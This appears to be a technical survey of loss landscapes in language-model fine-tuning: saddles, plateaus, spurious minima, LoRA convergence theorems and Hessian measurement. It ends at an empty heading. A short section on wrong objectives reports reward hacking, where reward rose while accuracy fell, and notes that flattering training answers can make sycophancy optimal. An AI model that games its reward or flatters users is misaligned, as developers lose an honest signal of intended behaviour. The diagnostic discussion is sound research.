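# Loss Landscapes and Local Minima in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models

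## What it means for fine-tuning to get stuck

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model follows instructions, solves problems or declines harmful requests. Training changes the weights in small steps, each meant to reduce a measure of error, but in general these steps are not guaranteed to reach the best weights available. Researchers ask whether fine-tuning stops short in practice, and whether a wider search of the weights would find better-behaved models. Both questions depend on what "stuck" means, and people use the word for at least four different conditions.

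### Loss, gradient and curvature

The measure of error is the loss, written L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together. The loss landscape is this number regarded as a height over the space of all possible weight settings. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

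θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over all the training data would take too much computation, so each step uses a small random batch of examples. The usual optimisers, Adam and AdamW, also rescale the step separately for each weight. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), which sets out this procedure, describes a language model's loss as highly non-linear and non-convex.

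A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so gradient descent with a suitable step size cannot converge to a worse point. Non-convex functions can have local minima that are not global, though some do not.

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. Under the standard definitions, set out in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020), a critical point is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, a global minimum if no point anywhere does, and a saddle point if it is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) calls a local minimum that is not global "spurious"; other papers call it "sub-optimal" or "bad". The Hessian,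 the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, helps distinguish these points because its eigenvalues give the curvature in a set of perpendicular directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive at a critical point, the point is a local minimum. If any is negative, the loss still falls in some direction. If none is negative but some are zero, the Hessian alone cannot determine whether the point is a minimum. A plateau is a region where the gradient is so small that training barely progresses, even though it has not reached a minimum.

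### Two small functions

The loss function f(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + 0.1x, with a single weight x, has zero slope at three points: a hump near x = 0.10, a minimum near x = 0.95 with a value of about −0.15, and a lower minimum near x = −1.05 with a value of about −0.35. Gradient descent starting at x = 2 with a learning rate of 0.1 moves to 1.39, 1.25 and 1.17, then settles near 0.95. Every small move from there raises f. To reach the lower minimum, x would have to cross the hump, which means f would first have to rise by about 0.16, and gradient descent with small steps never increases f. Starting at x = −2 leads straight to the lower minimum, so in this example the starting point determines which minimum gradient descent reaches.

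Sun and colleagues use f(a, b) = (ab − 1)² as the simplest possible linear network, with two weights whose product should equal 1. This function is not convex, because the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have the value 0 while the origin, halfway between them, has the value 1. Yet it has no spurious minimum. The gradient vanishes only at the origin and along the curve ab = 1, where every point is a global minimum. The origin is a saddle, since the Hessian there has eigenvalues +2 and −2. Near the origin, the function rises if a and b move in opposite directions and falls if they move in the same direction.

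With small steps, gradient descent ends at this saddle only if it starts exactly on the line a = −b. Kim and colleagues cite a general theorem that gradient descent from a random start almost surely does not converge to a saddle that has a direction of negative curvature. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the escape can take. From a = b = 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent takes about 320 steps to reach a = b = 0.5. The function stays above 0.99 for the first 200 of them, so the run would look finished to anyone watching the curve.

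### What fine-tuning optimises

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with example answers. For a prompt x and answer y, the loss is −log p(y | x), averaged over the data, where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives the answer. Because a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, this loss penalizes the model for each token of the answer to which it gives low probability. Training is typically short. For example, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) makes three passes over the data while lowering the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵.

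Reinforcement learning fine-tuning needs no example answers. The model, which researchers call a policy, samples its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Select and Improve* (2026) defines the objective as maximising the expected reward over the model's own answers, and the negative of that expected reward serves as the loss. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others. Developers often run the stages of fine-tuning in sequence. The open model family in *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then tuning on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning.

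Either kind of training can change all the weights or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a correction to it, giving W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. B starts at zero so that training begins from the pretrained model. A starts at random because if both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero, as they are at the origin of (ab − 1)². Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found in experiments that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium supervised datasets and in reinforcement learning. Multiplying two trainable matrices adds another source of non-convexity, but Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any spurious minima have high rank and large magnitude.

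All these methods start from pretrained weights, whereas most of the classical theory of neural network training assumes random ones. The difference matters because, as in the one-variable example, where descent ends depends on where it begins. Pretraining may have put the weights where descent can easily reach good solutions, or on the wrong side of a hump, and we can't tell which from results about random starts.

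### Why a critical point in many dimensions is probably a saddle

For about a decade, a counting argument has been the usual reason not to worry about spurious minima in large networks. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) brought it into machine learning from statistical physics in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*.

A Hessian has as many eigenvalues as the model has weights, and a strict minimum needs all of them to be positive. Suppose the loss were a random function whose Hessian resembled a random symmetric matrix, with eigenvalues spread evenly on both sides of zero. If their signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all N were positive would be 1 in 2ᴺ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred weights. The true chance for a random matrix is far smaller, because its eigenvalues repel one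 another and so are less likely to all fall on one side of zero. Dean and Majumdar calculated in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* that it falls as exp(−0.2747N²). For a hundred weights, that leading term alone gives roughly 10⁻¹¹⁹³, and language models have billions of weights.

The less often quoted half of the argument is that in random functions of this kind, the curvature at a critical point depends on its height. Many eigenvalues of the Hessian are negative at high critical points, while all of them can be positive near the lowest level, so nearly all minima are almost as good as the best. Dauphin and colleagues concluded that a run stalled at high loss had most likely met a saddle and the plateau around it. They tested this on a small network trained on shrunken images, locating critical points with Newton's method, which is attracted to saddles, unlike gradient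 descent. As predicted, critical points with higher loss had a larger share of negative eigenvalues.

This argument is a heuristic, and its weakest premise is that the loss behaves like a random function. A trained network's loss depends on structured data and a structured architecture. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) reviews evidence that the Hessians of trained networks have many eigenvalues near zero, a few far from it, and finer clusters that random-matrix models miss. The pattern appears even in very small networks, and Arjevani attributes it to symmetries that the real data and architecture slightly break. The paper analyzes three-layer networks in detail but only sketches the analysis for transformers, the architecture language models use. Still, if most eigenvalues are close to zero for structural reasons, the calculation about random signs does not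 apply to them.

The argument also counts critical points, but gradient descent does not pick one at random. It moves downhill and, by the theorem above, avoids saddles. We can therefore infer little about which minimum a run will end in from the fact that saddles vastly outnumber minima.

Even the 2014 measurement by Dauphin and colleagues is in doubt. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) ran a method from the same family 100 times on a small network. Only 14% of the runs reached likely critical points. Another 28% stopped in regions where the gradient was nonzero but the curvature along it was zero, so a Newton-type method had no useful step to take. The flattest points along these runs showed the same relation between loss and negative curvature as in 2014, even though most of them were not critical points.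 The points that Dauphin and colleagues measured may also have been mostly noncritical.

Spurious minima provably exist in neural networks. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) constructs them for networks of any width. Its most general theorem for smooth networks requires specially chosen training targets, and the existence of these minima does not mean that training reaches them. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) proves that they occur in two-layer networks with 6 to 20 units, and in its experiments training often ended in them. They became much rarer when the networks had slightly more units than necessary, which is somewhat reassuring for models as large as today's.

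Large models may not end training at a minimum at all. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) found negative eigenvalues in the Hessians of its training runs, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found them in the Hessian of a 120-billion-parameter language model, measured on the text used for the test. The saddle-point argument is still a good reason to doubt that a flat loss curve marks a minimum, but it gives little reason to believe that fine-tuning has no spurious minima.

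### Four conditions that go by the same name

Sun and colleagues split the error of an optimiser in a way that helps here. Let L* be the lowest possible loss, L(now) the loss when training stops, and L(∞) the loss that the same run would reach if it continued for ever:

L(now) − L* = [L(now) − L(∞)] + [L(∞) − L*]

**A spurious minimum of the training loss** makes the second bracket large, and more steps of the same kind will not help. Showing that a run is stuck in one requires finding weights where the gradient is close to zero and the loss does not curve downward in any direction, and other weights, for the same model and data, with clearly lower training loss. Finding weights with a better test score is not enough, since two models can have equal training loss and different test scores. The remedies are starting from different weights, adding enough noise to cross the barrier, or using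 a search method that looks beyond nearby weights.

**A plateau** makes the first bracket large, because the run is still making progress, but slowly. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced plateaus by raising the learning rate to its peak within 16 steps. Early in pretraining the landscape curves sharply, and plain gradient descent becomes unstable once the learning rate η exceeds 2 divided by the largest Hessian eigenvalue. The loss spiked and then levelled off. A minimum didn't cause the plateau, and raising the learning rate more slowly fixed it.

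Reinforcement learning can also get stuck on a plateau. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the reward gradient for a prompt shrinks towards zero when the rewards of the model's answers barely vary, even if those rewards are poor. For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number z and answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), earning a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p), while the slope of the supervised loss −log p has size 1 − p. At p = 0.001, the supervised slope is 0.999 and the reward slope is about 0.001, a thousand times smaller, although the model has nearly all the possible reward still to gain.

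With the older language models GPT-2 and T5-base, Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of the seven datasets they examined. A higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and a bonus for varied answers did not solve the problem. A short phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

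**A policy that has stopped exploring** is easy to confuse with a plateau, and the two often occur together. In the example just given, a group of eight sampled answers contains no correct one 99.2% of the time. Every answer then earns the same reward, so there are no differences for GRPO to use. Sampling thousands of answers would fix the estimate of the slope, but the exact slope would still be 0.001. Razin and colleagues separated the two effects in controlled experiments, where progress remained extremely slow even when insufficient exploration could not be the cause. Checking how varied the samples are and whether any are correct can reveal failed exploration. A model can lose that variety during training, which researchers call entropy collapse. The remedies are more varied sampling, easier prompts, or demonstrations of answers that the model would not produce unaided.

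**A good minimum of the wrong objective** is still a success for the optimiser. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, reports a run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the reward but fails at what the reward was meant to measure. Inspecting gradients or curvature will not reveal the problem, so detecting it requires a separate measure of the intended behaviour. A milder mismatch between the objective and the intended result is routine. The Olmo 3 developers found that preference tuning works best if it stops early, before reaching the minimum.

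Verma's troubleshooting guide already treats several of these failures as distinct, though it has no entry for spurious minima. When the reward is stuck at zero, the guide recommends first checking the spread of rewards within a group and the code that extracts the answers. For entropy collapse, the first things to check are the entropy, the spread of rewards and the length of the answers. When the success rate is flat but the model earns some reward, the guide recommends asking whether the model can do the task at all. When the reward rises but test results fall, it recommends auditing the reward.

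For alignment, the wrong objective probably matters most. If the example answers flatter the user, a flattering model can be the global minimum, and a stronger optimiser will only find it sooner. Wider exploration could still help in one case, where many weight settings fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other inputs, and the wider search tends to find the better-behaved ones.

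## Proofs about LoRA fine-tuning

Most theorems about spurious minima in fine-tuning concern LoRA. LoRA's loss is non-convex both because the network is non-linear and because the trained update is a product of two matrices. Mathematicians had studied such products long before language models, so they have good tools for analyzing them. They deal with the network's non-linearity by making assumptions, and how far the theorems apply to real fine-tuning depends mostly on those assumptions.

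### How a product can create a spurious minimum

LoRA's correction to a pretrained matrix W₀, leaving out the constant γ, is X = ABᵀ. If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then A is m by r and B is n by r, so X has rank at most r. B starts at zero, so X does too.

Suppose the loss for a two-by-two update is

f(X) = (x₁₁ − 2)² + (x₂₂ − 1)² + 3(x₁₂² + x₂₁²)

This function is convex, and its only minimum is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. LoRA with r = 1 can't reach that matrix, which has rank 2. The lowest loss it can reach is 1, at the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0. The diagonal matrix with entries 0 and 1 is also a local minimum, with a loss of 4. To get from this worse minimum to the better one, a rank-1 matrix must either gain off-diagonal entries or shrink to zero, and the lowest peak loss on any such path is 4.125. Gradient descent with small steps ends at the worse minimum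 whenever the first entry of A starts close enough to zero.

With r = 2, the point that was a minimum becomes a saddle. A and B each have a spare column, and small entries in those columns can supply part of the missing 2, which immediately lowers the loss. Most of the proofs below use some version of this spare column.

### If the network behaves linearly

When fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, the model's output may change almost in proportion to the move:

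f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

Here f is the model's output for an input x, and θ₀ denotes the pretrained weights. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "kernel behaviour" for training in which this approximation holds and the gradient for each input stays nearly fixed. The name comes from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the table of inner products between the gradients for different inputs, which determines how training proceeds under these conditions.

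In full supervised fine-tuning, kernel behaviour would make every local minimum a global one. The usual losses are convex in the model's outputs, so if the outputs are linear in the weights, the loss is convex in the weights too. This argument does not carry over to reinforcement learning. In the earlier example of a policy with one adjustable number z, the negative of the expected reward, −1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is not convex even in z.

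Malladi and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide pretrained models show kernel behaviour when the prompt turns the new task into one that an infinitely wide model could already do perfectly. They then tested RoBERTa-base, a small model trained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. A predictor built from the fixed kernel came close to ordinary fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and fine-tuning also showed kernel behaviour on 8 of those. When classifying questions by type with 16 examples per class, the kernel predictor reached only 56.0% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. The prompt for that task was just a colon, which may have given the model too little information about the task.

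Their test for linearity was lenient. A task passed if the linearised model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so up to half could have come from non-linear changes. The experiments also used few examples and short labels, a very different setting from training a model to write long answers. For LoRA, they proved that a large enough rank leaves the kernel nearly unchanged, but they treated one of the two factors as fixed random numbers, which removes the non-convexity of the product.

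### The rank that removes spurious minima

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime Has No Spurious Local Minima*, kept the linear approximation but let both factors train. Their loss is convex in X and non-convex in A and B. For a model with K outputs and N training examples, they proved that some global minimum has a rank r satisfying r(r+1)/2 ≤ KN, and that LoRA has no spurious minima if

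r(r+1)/2 > KN

The proof considers second-order stationary points, where the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature. These points include every local minimum. If such a point has a spare column, it must be a global minimum, because the loss is convex in X and we could otherwise use the spare column to lower the loss, as in the two-by-two example.

The remaining step is to show that training cannot stop with all r columns in use. At such a point, the gradient with respect to X would have to balance the weight decay in r independent directions, which gives r(r+1)/2 equations. But the linearised loss depends on X only through K outputs for each of N examples, so the gradient has at most KN degrees of freedom. If r(r+1)/2 exceeds KN, adding a small random term to the loss almost surely leaves the equations without a solution. The theorem covers only losses with this extra term,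 which nobody adds in practice, but the term can be made arbitrarily small, so that the solution is nearly optimal for the original loss.

With K = 2 classes and N = 1,000 examples, KN is 2,000 and the condition requires a rank r of at least 63, since 63 × 64/2 = 2,016 and 62 × 63/2 = 1,953. When a model generates text, K is the size of its vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and 1,000 predicted tokens, KN is 32 million and r must be at least 8,000. A thousand answers of 200 tokens each would raise the required rank to about 113,000, more than the number of rows or columns in most weight matrices. Kim and colleagues give 4, 8 and 16 as typical LoRA ranks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a run at rank 8 may still have no spurious minima, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

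Jang and colleagues trained linearised versions of RoBERTa-base on six language tasks with 32 examples and two classes, for which the theorem requires a rank of 11. Runs at different ranks reached the same final loss, but lower-rank runs took longer, and the researchers suspected plateaus or saddles were the cause. Because the networks were linear by construction, their agreement with the theorem is little evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is linear enough for it to apply.

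### Dropping the linear approximation

Instead of linearity, Kim and colleagues assumed conditions on the shape of the loss near the best solution. Their theorem uses singular values. Any matrix is a sum of perpendicular rank-one pieces, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the sizes of those pieces. Weight decay of strength λ on A and B has the same effect as a penalty of λ times the sum of the singular values of the update X, which favours updates with few pieces.

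They assume that full fine-tuning with this penalty has a global minimum X* of rank r*, no larger than the LoRA rank r. Write f for the loss without the penalty. The first condition, restricted strong convexity, requires a constant α > 0 such that

⟨∇f(X) − ∇f(X*), X − X*⟩ ≥ α‖X − X*‖²

for every X of rank at most r within distance D of X*. In effect, the slope must keep pointing back towards X*. The second, restricted smoothness, requires the curvature of f at those points to be at most β in the directions that adjust the existing rows and columns of X.

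Their Theorem 1 concerns every second-order stationary point within distance D of X*:

- In the "special regime", where 2α > β, it is a global minimum.
- In the "generic regime", where 2α ≤ β, it is either a global minimum or a spurious solution that uses all r columns, with σᵣ at least 2α/β times the r*-th singular value.

To see why a spurious solution needs high rank, suppose training has stopped at an X whose smallest rank-one component has size σᵣ. Turning that component towards the direction in which the loss falls fastest meets an opposing curvature of at most βσᵣ. If σᵣ is tiny, almost nothing opposes the turn, so X can be stable only if there is no useful descent left, which makes it a global minimum. A spurious solution therefore needs a substantial σᵣ.

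The theorem also gives a lower bound on how far a spurious solution lies from X*, and Kim and colleagues conclude that such solutions are large. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the bound depends on the spurious solution's own singular values. It therefore sets no fixed minimum size, and it becomes trivial when the singular values beyond the r*-th are small.

The assumption α > 0 excludes any spurious minimum that the network's own non-linearity might create among low-rank updates within distance D. Suppose there is no weight decay and full fine-tuning could also stop at another such update X. The gradient would be zero at both X and X*, so the left side of the inequality would be zero, which is only possible if X = X*. The same conclusion holds with weight decay. The theorem therefore shows only that multiplying A by B adds few new spurious minima.

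### Why ordinary training should avoid the spurious solutions

Kim and colleagues argue that zero initialisation and weight decay both steer training towards the global minimum. LoRA starts at X = 0, and fine-tuning usually needs only a small change. With weight decay, the singular values of X* can sum to at most the pretrained model's loss divided by λ, because otherwise X = 0 would have a lower penalised loss than X*. This limit is loose. For a starting loss of 0.5 and λ = 0.01 it is 50, but Kim and colleagues measured α and β only within a distance of D = 5.

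Weight decay may well favour low rank too, but their result does not establish this at ordinary settings. They prove that if stochastic gradient descent converges, its final update is close to a matrix whose rank is at most b log(ε/4)/log(1 − μλ), where b is the batch size, μ the learning rate, λ the weight decay coefficient and ε the allowed relative error. With λ = 0.01, ε = 0.01, and the batch size of 128 and learning rate of 0.005 from one of their experiments, the bound is about 15 million, although the rank of these matrices cannot exceed 768.

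### What Kim and colleagues measured

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to classify the sentiment of film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. To estimate α and β, they sampled 1,000 low-rank updates around the solution with λ = 0.01 and looked at the last layer. The last column below, calculated from their ratios, shows how large the weakest piece of a spurious solution must be relative to the r*-th.

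| LoRA rank | α | β | β/α | 2α/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0061 | 0.0492 | 8.0 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.0029 | 0.0539 | 18.7 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.0726 | 320.8 | 0.006 |
| 64 | −0.0445 | 0.3371 | – | – |

None of these cases is in the special regime, which requires β/α below 2. At rank 8, the weakest piece of a spurious solution must be at least a quarter the size of the r*-th, which would be easy to notice. At rank 32, this minimum falls to 0.6%. At rank 64, α is negative, so the theorem does not apply. Sampling also makes the results look better than they are, because the smallest of 1,000 samples can only overestimate the true α and the largest can only underestimate β.

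Kim and colleagues suggest that lower ranks give a more favourable landscape, whereas Jang and colleagues' theorem needs a high rank. But part of the trend in the table follows from the definitions, because raising the rank admits more matrices, which cannot increase the true α or decrease the true β.

To check whether a low-rank global minimum exists, they ran full fine-tuning with the penalty on singular values and recorded the highest rank among the trained updates. On SST-2 it was 749 without weight decay, 107 at λ = 0.001, 5 at 0.005, 3 at 0.01 and 1 at 0.1. The paper states that the rank is below typical LoRA ranks for every λ of 0.001 or more, but the 107 it reports at 0.001 contradicts this. On an image task the rank also fell, from 752 to 1, but there weight decay substantially reduced test accuracy. All of these are the ranks at which training ended, so they are the ranks of global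 minima only if training found a global minimum, which is still in question.

Finally, they started LoRA from bad points, with λ = 0.01 and r = 8. When they drew both factors from a wide normal distribution, training got stuck at a solution with high rank, large size and poor test accuracy. They call this failing "loudly" because it is easy to spot. Three narrower random starts led to the same low loss as the standard start.

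This shows that a bad enough start can ruin a run, but it hardly tests the theorem. The typical starting update had a size of at least 87, far outside the distance of 5 used for α and β, whether the stated width of 1/5 is a variance or a standard deviation. The plots show loss, accuracy, rank and size, which aren't enough to distinguish a spurious minimum from a plateau.

### Later work on the assumptions

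Two papers from October 2026 examine these conditions further. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves without linearisation that, when training includes the penalty on singular values, some global minimum has a rank r with r(r+1)/2 ≤ m × rank(H). Here H holds the inputs that reach the adapted matrix during training, and the data loss depends on the update X only through the product XH. For a 768-by-768 matrix and varied inputs, this allows ranks up to 1,085, which is no restriction because the rank cannot exceed 768. The paper's limit for attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, is tighter. A query update in a single attention head of Qwen2.5-1.5B needs a rank of at most 128. This supports the assumption that a low-rank minimum exists, but does not show that rank 8 is enough.

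They also proved that for every LoRA rank r ≥ 2 and every λ > 0, there is a smooth non-convex loss for which A = B = 0 is a local minimum but not a global one. Weight decay can cause this by itself. Near zero, the change in the loss depends on products of entries of A and B, while the penalty grows with their squares. If λ is larger than the greatest singular value of the gradient at the pretrained weights, the penalty outweighs the change in the loss in every direction, even if better solutions exist further away. This minimum has rank zero and lies where LoRA starts, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues describe. The two results are consistent because this kind of loss violates the condition α > 0.

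Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, extended the theorem of Kim and colleagues by showing that extra rank can make up for poor curvature. Rewritten in terms of α and β, their condition for having no spurious minima is

r/r* > (β/α − 1)²

With the measured β/α of 8.0 and r* = 3, the theorem would apply only at a rank of about 148 or higher, but α was already negative at rank 64. At rank 8, it would apply only if β/α were below 2.6. Zhang and colleagues also require their curvature bounds to hold in more directions, which can only raise the ratio. So the theorem covers new cases in principle, but not the one that Kim and colleagues measured.

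Zhang and colleagues adapted one matrix of a small language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Raising the rank from 4 to 256 lowered the loss on held-out data from 0.850 to 0.775. That fits their theory, but a higher rank also lets the model represent better solutions, so the improvement may not come from fewer spurious minima. They also show that α depends on the training data. If many examples test the same few directions of the update, the loss barely curves in the other directions and the guarantee weakens. Training on data chosen to cover the directions more evenly gave better accuracy, especially at low rank.

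### Whether gradient descent converges

Theorems about stationary points matter for training only if training ends at one. Kim et al. and Jang et al. both rely on two earlier results. The first is Lee et al.'s 2016 saddle-avoidance theorem, mentioned earlier. The second is a similar result that Ge et al. proved in 2015 for stochastic gradient descent with added noise. It applies to functions whose stationary points are all either local minima or saddles with a direction of negative curvature.

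Both results apply only if the run converges. The 2016 theorem also assumes a random start over all the trained weights, whereas LoRA always starts with B = 0. A random start has zero probability of having B = 0, so a result about almost all starts may not hold for LoRA's. LoRA probably escapes its saddles in practice, but these theorems don't prove it. They also don't cover Adam, which most people use.

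Convergence proofs usually need a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, but multiplying LoRA's factors A and B removes that limit even if the original loss has one. In *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, Mu and Klabjan (2025) used a learning rate that shrinks as the factors or the gradient grow. They proved that the smallest squared gradient norm seen in T steps falls at least as fast as 1/log T, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. If the factors stay bounded, the rate improves to 1/T. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives polynomial convergence guarantees for training with and without random batches.

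A small gradient does not mean a good solution, though. Mu and Klabjan guarantee only that training approaches some stationary point, which could be a saddle or a spurious minimum. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* proves a stronger result for the simpler problem of matrix factorisation, where training from a small initialisation ends near the best solution and smaller initialisations give lower final error. This supports starting near zero, but the result does not cover neural networks.

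### Full fine-tuning

Less has been proved about full fine-tuning. Outside the kernel regime, the known guarantees require enormous networks. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Low Rank Adaptation Methods*, object that Jang and colleagues rely on a convexity that neural networks do not have. They start their own comparison from an existing theorem that a fully connected network has no spurious minima if every layer is at least 2m(n+1)ˡ wide, for m outputs, n examples and depth l. With two outputs, 1,000 examples and a depth of 2, the required width is about 4 million. Their corresponding condition for LoRA replaces the exponent l with 2l, which raises the required rank to about 4 trillion in the same example.

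Liu and colleagues conclude that LoRA has a worse landscape than full fine-tuning. But both conditions are sufficient, not necessary, for ruling out spurious minima, so failing to meet them does not show that either method has such minima. Liu and colleagues also reach their conclusion by comparing the regions in which the gradient stays large until the loss is near zero. The region they can guarantee is smaller for LoRA, but this argument assumes random initial weights. According to *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), theories of LoRA typically make a similar simplification by treating the pretrained weights as random or unstructured.

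### Behaviour outside the training data

These landscape theorems all concern training loss. Jang and colleagues also bound the expected loss on new examples, but only for linearised models and for examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data. None of the results covers a model's behaviour on other kinds of input.

The analysis by Nguyen-Chi and colleagues shows that two updates X and X′ with XH = X′H give identical predictions on every training example, but they can differ on other inputs. Suppose the inputs to the adapted matrix during training are all multiples of (1, 0). The updates (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have the same data loss, but on the input (0, 1) the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 5. With weight decay, the first has a lower total loss because it is smaller, whether or not its behaviour on the new input is what the developers wanted.

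## Curvature and basins around a single model

The theorems about LoRA make assumptions about curvature that researchers can test by measuring real models. A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute or store. Researchers instead estimate a few of its eigenvalues, plot the loss along a few lines through weight space, or add random noise to the weights and record how the score changes. These methods describe only the region around one model.

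### Estimating eigenvalues

Multiplying the Hessian H by a vector v does not require H itself. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

The formula is inaccurate if the step ε is too large, but if ε is too small, rounding errors overwhelm the difference between the two nearly equal gradients.

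The Lanczos algorithm uses such products. It starts from a random unit vector, multiplies it by H, subtracts the part of the result that lies along earlier vectors, and repeats. After m multiplications, the eigenvalues of a small m-by-m matrix approximate those of H, starting with the most extreme ones. Averaging over random starts gives an estimate of the spectrum, meaning how many eigenvalues lie near each value. Apart from numerical error, each eigenvalue of the small matrix equals the curvature of the loss along some direction in parameter space. A single negative eigenvalue therefore shows that the loss curves downward in some direction, though it may also do so when all the eigenvalues of the small matrix are positive.

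*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* makes this practical for models too large for one processor by having each processor shift and store only its own share of the weights. In its tests on Pythia-160M, a small open model, a few eigenvalues stood clearly apart from the rest when the step size ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², they no longer stood out, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix.

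The 120-billion-parameter model whose negative eigenvalues came up earlier was OpenAI's open-weight model. The study measured its curvature on 64-token passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The negative eigenvalues were very large, but the estimate used only ten Lanczos steps and one dataset, and the study calls the plot "only indicative" because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. The study also overstates the result by interpreting the negative eigenvalues as directions of steep descent. Negative curvature means that the slope becomes steeper as the weights move, not that it is already steep.

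The choice of text is a bigger problem for fine-tuning, because a model can be at a minimum of one loss and on a slope of another. Negative curvature on Wikipedia articles therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's fine-tuning reached a minimum of its own objective. The study does not estimate a spectrum for any fine-tuning loss.

A common shortcut is to measure each layer's curvature separately. In a test of this shortcut on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, moving one layer changed that layer's gradient very differently from moving all layers together, with an average cosine similarity of 0.31 between the two changes. In a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, measured on a fine-tuning loss, the similarity was close to zero, though rounding errors may explain part of that. The similarity was much higher in the coding model's final layer. This gives mild support to Kim and colleagues'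 choice to measure the curvature of LoRA's loss only in the last layer, although they used a different model.

### Random slices

A simpler method is to pick a random direction δ and plot L(θ + αδ) against α, or to pick two directions and plot a surface. Jin, Yang and colleagues (*From Weeks to Hours*, 2026) plotted such a surface for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and found a nearly parabolic bowl around the starting weights. They also ran a brief LoRA training to find the directions that matter most for fine-tuning, and the curvature varied widely among those directions. Zhou and colleagues plotted random slices throughout the pretraining of two small models. The bowls widened early in training, and later, smaller batches produced wider bowls than larger batches did.

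A point can look like a minimum along random directions even when it isn't one. Along a random direction of length 1, the expected curvature is the average of all the Hessian's eigenvalues. Suppose the Hessian has a million eigenvalues, of which 999,999 are 1 and one is −1,000. The average is 0.999, so practically every random slice looks like a bowl, although the loss curves sharply downward in one direction.

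Random slices also understate the slope. In a model with 7 billion weights, the slope along a random direction is typically about 1/84,000 of the slope along the gradient. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note that their own random slices show no direction that lowers the loss, even though their models can't be at strict minima, since further fine-tuning improves them.

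### Do a few directions carry most of the curvature?

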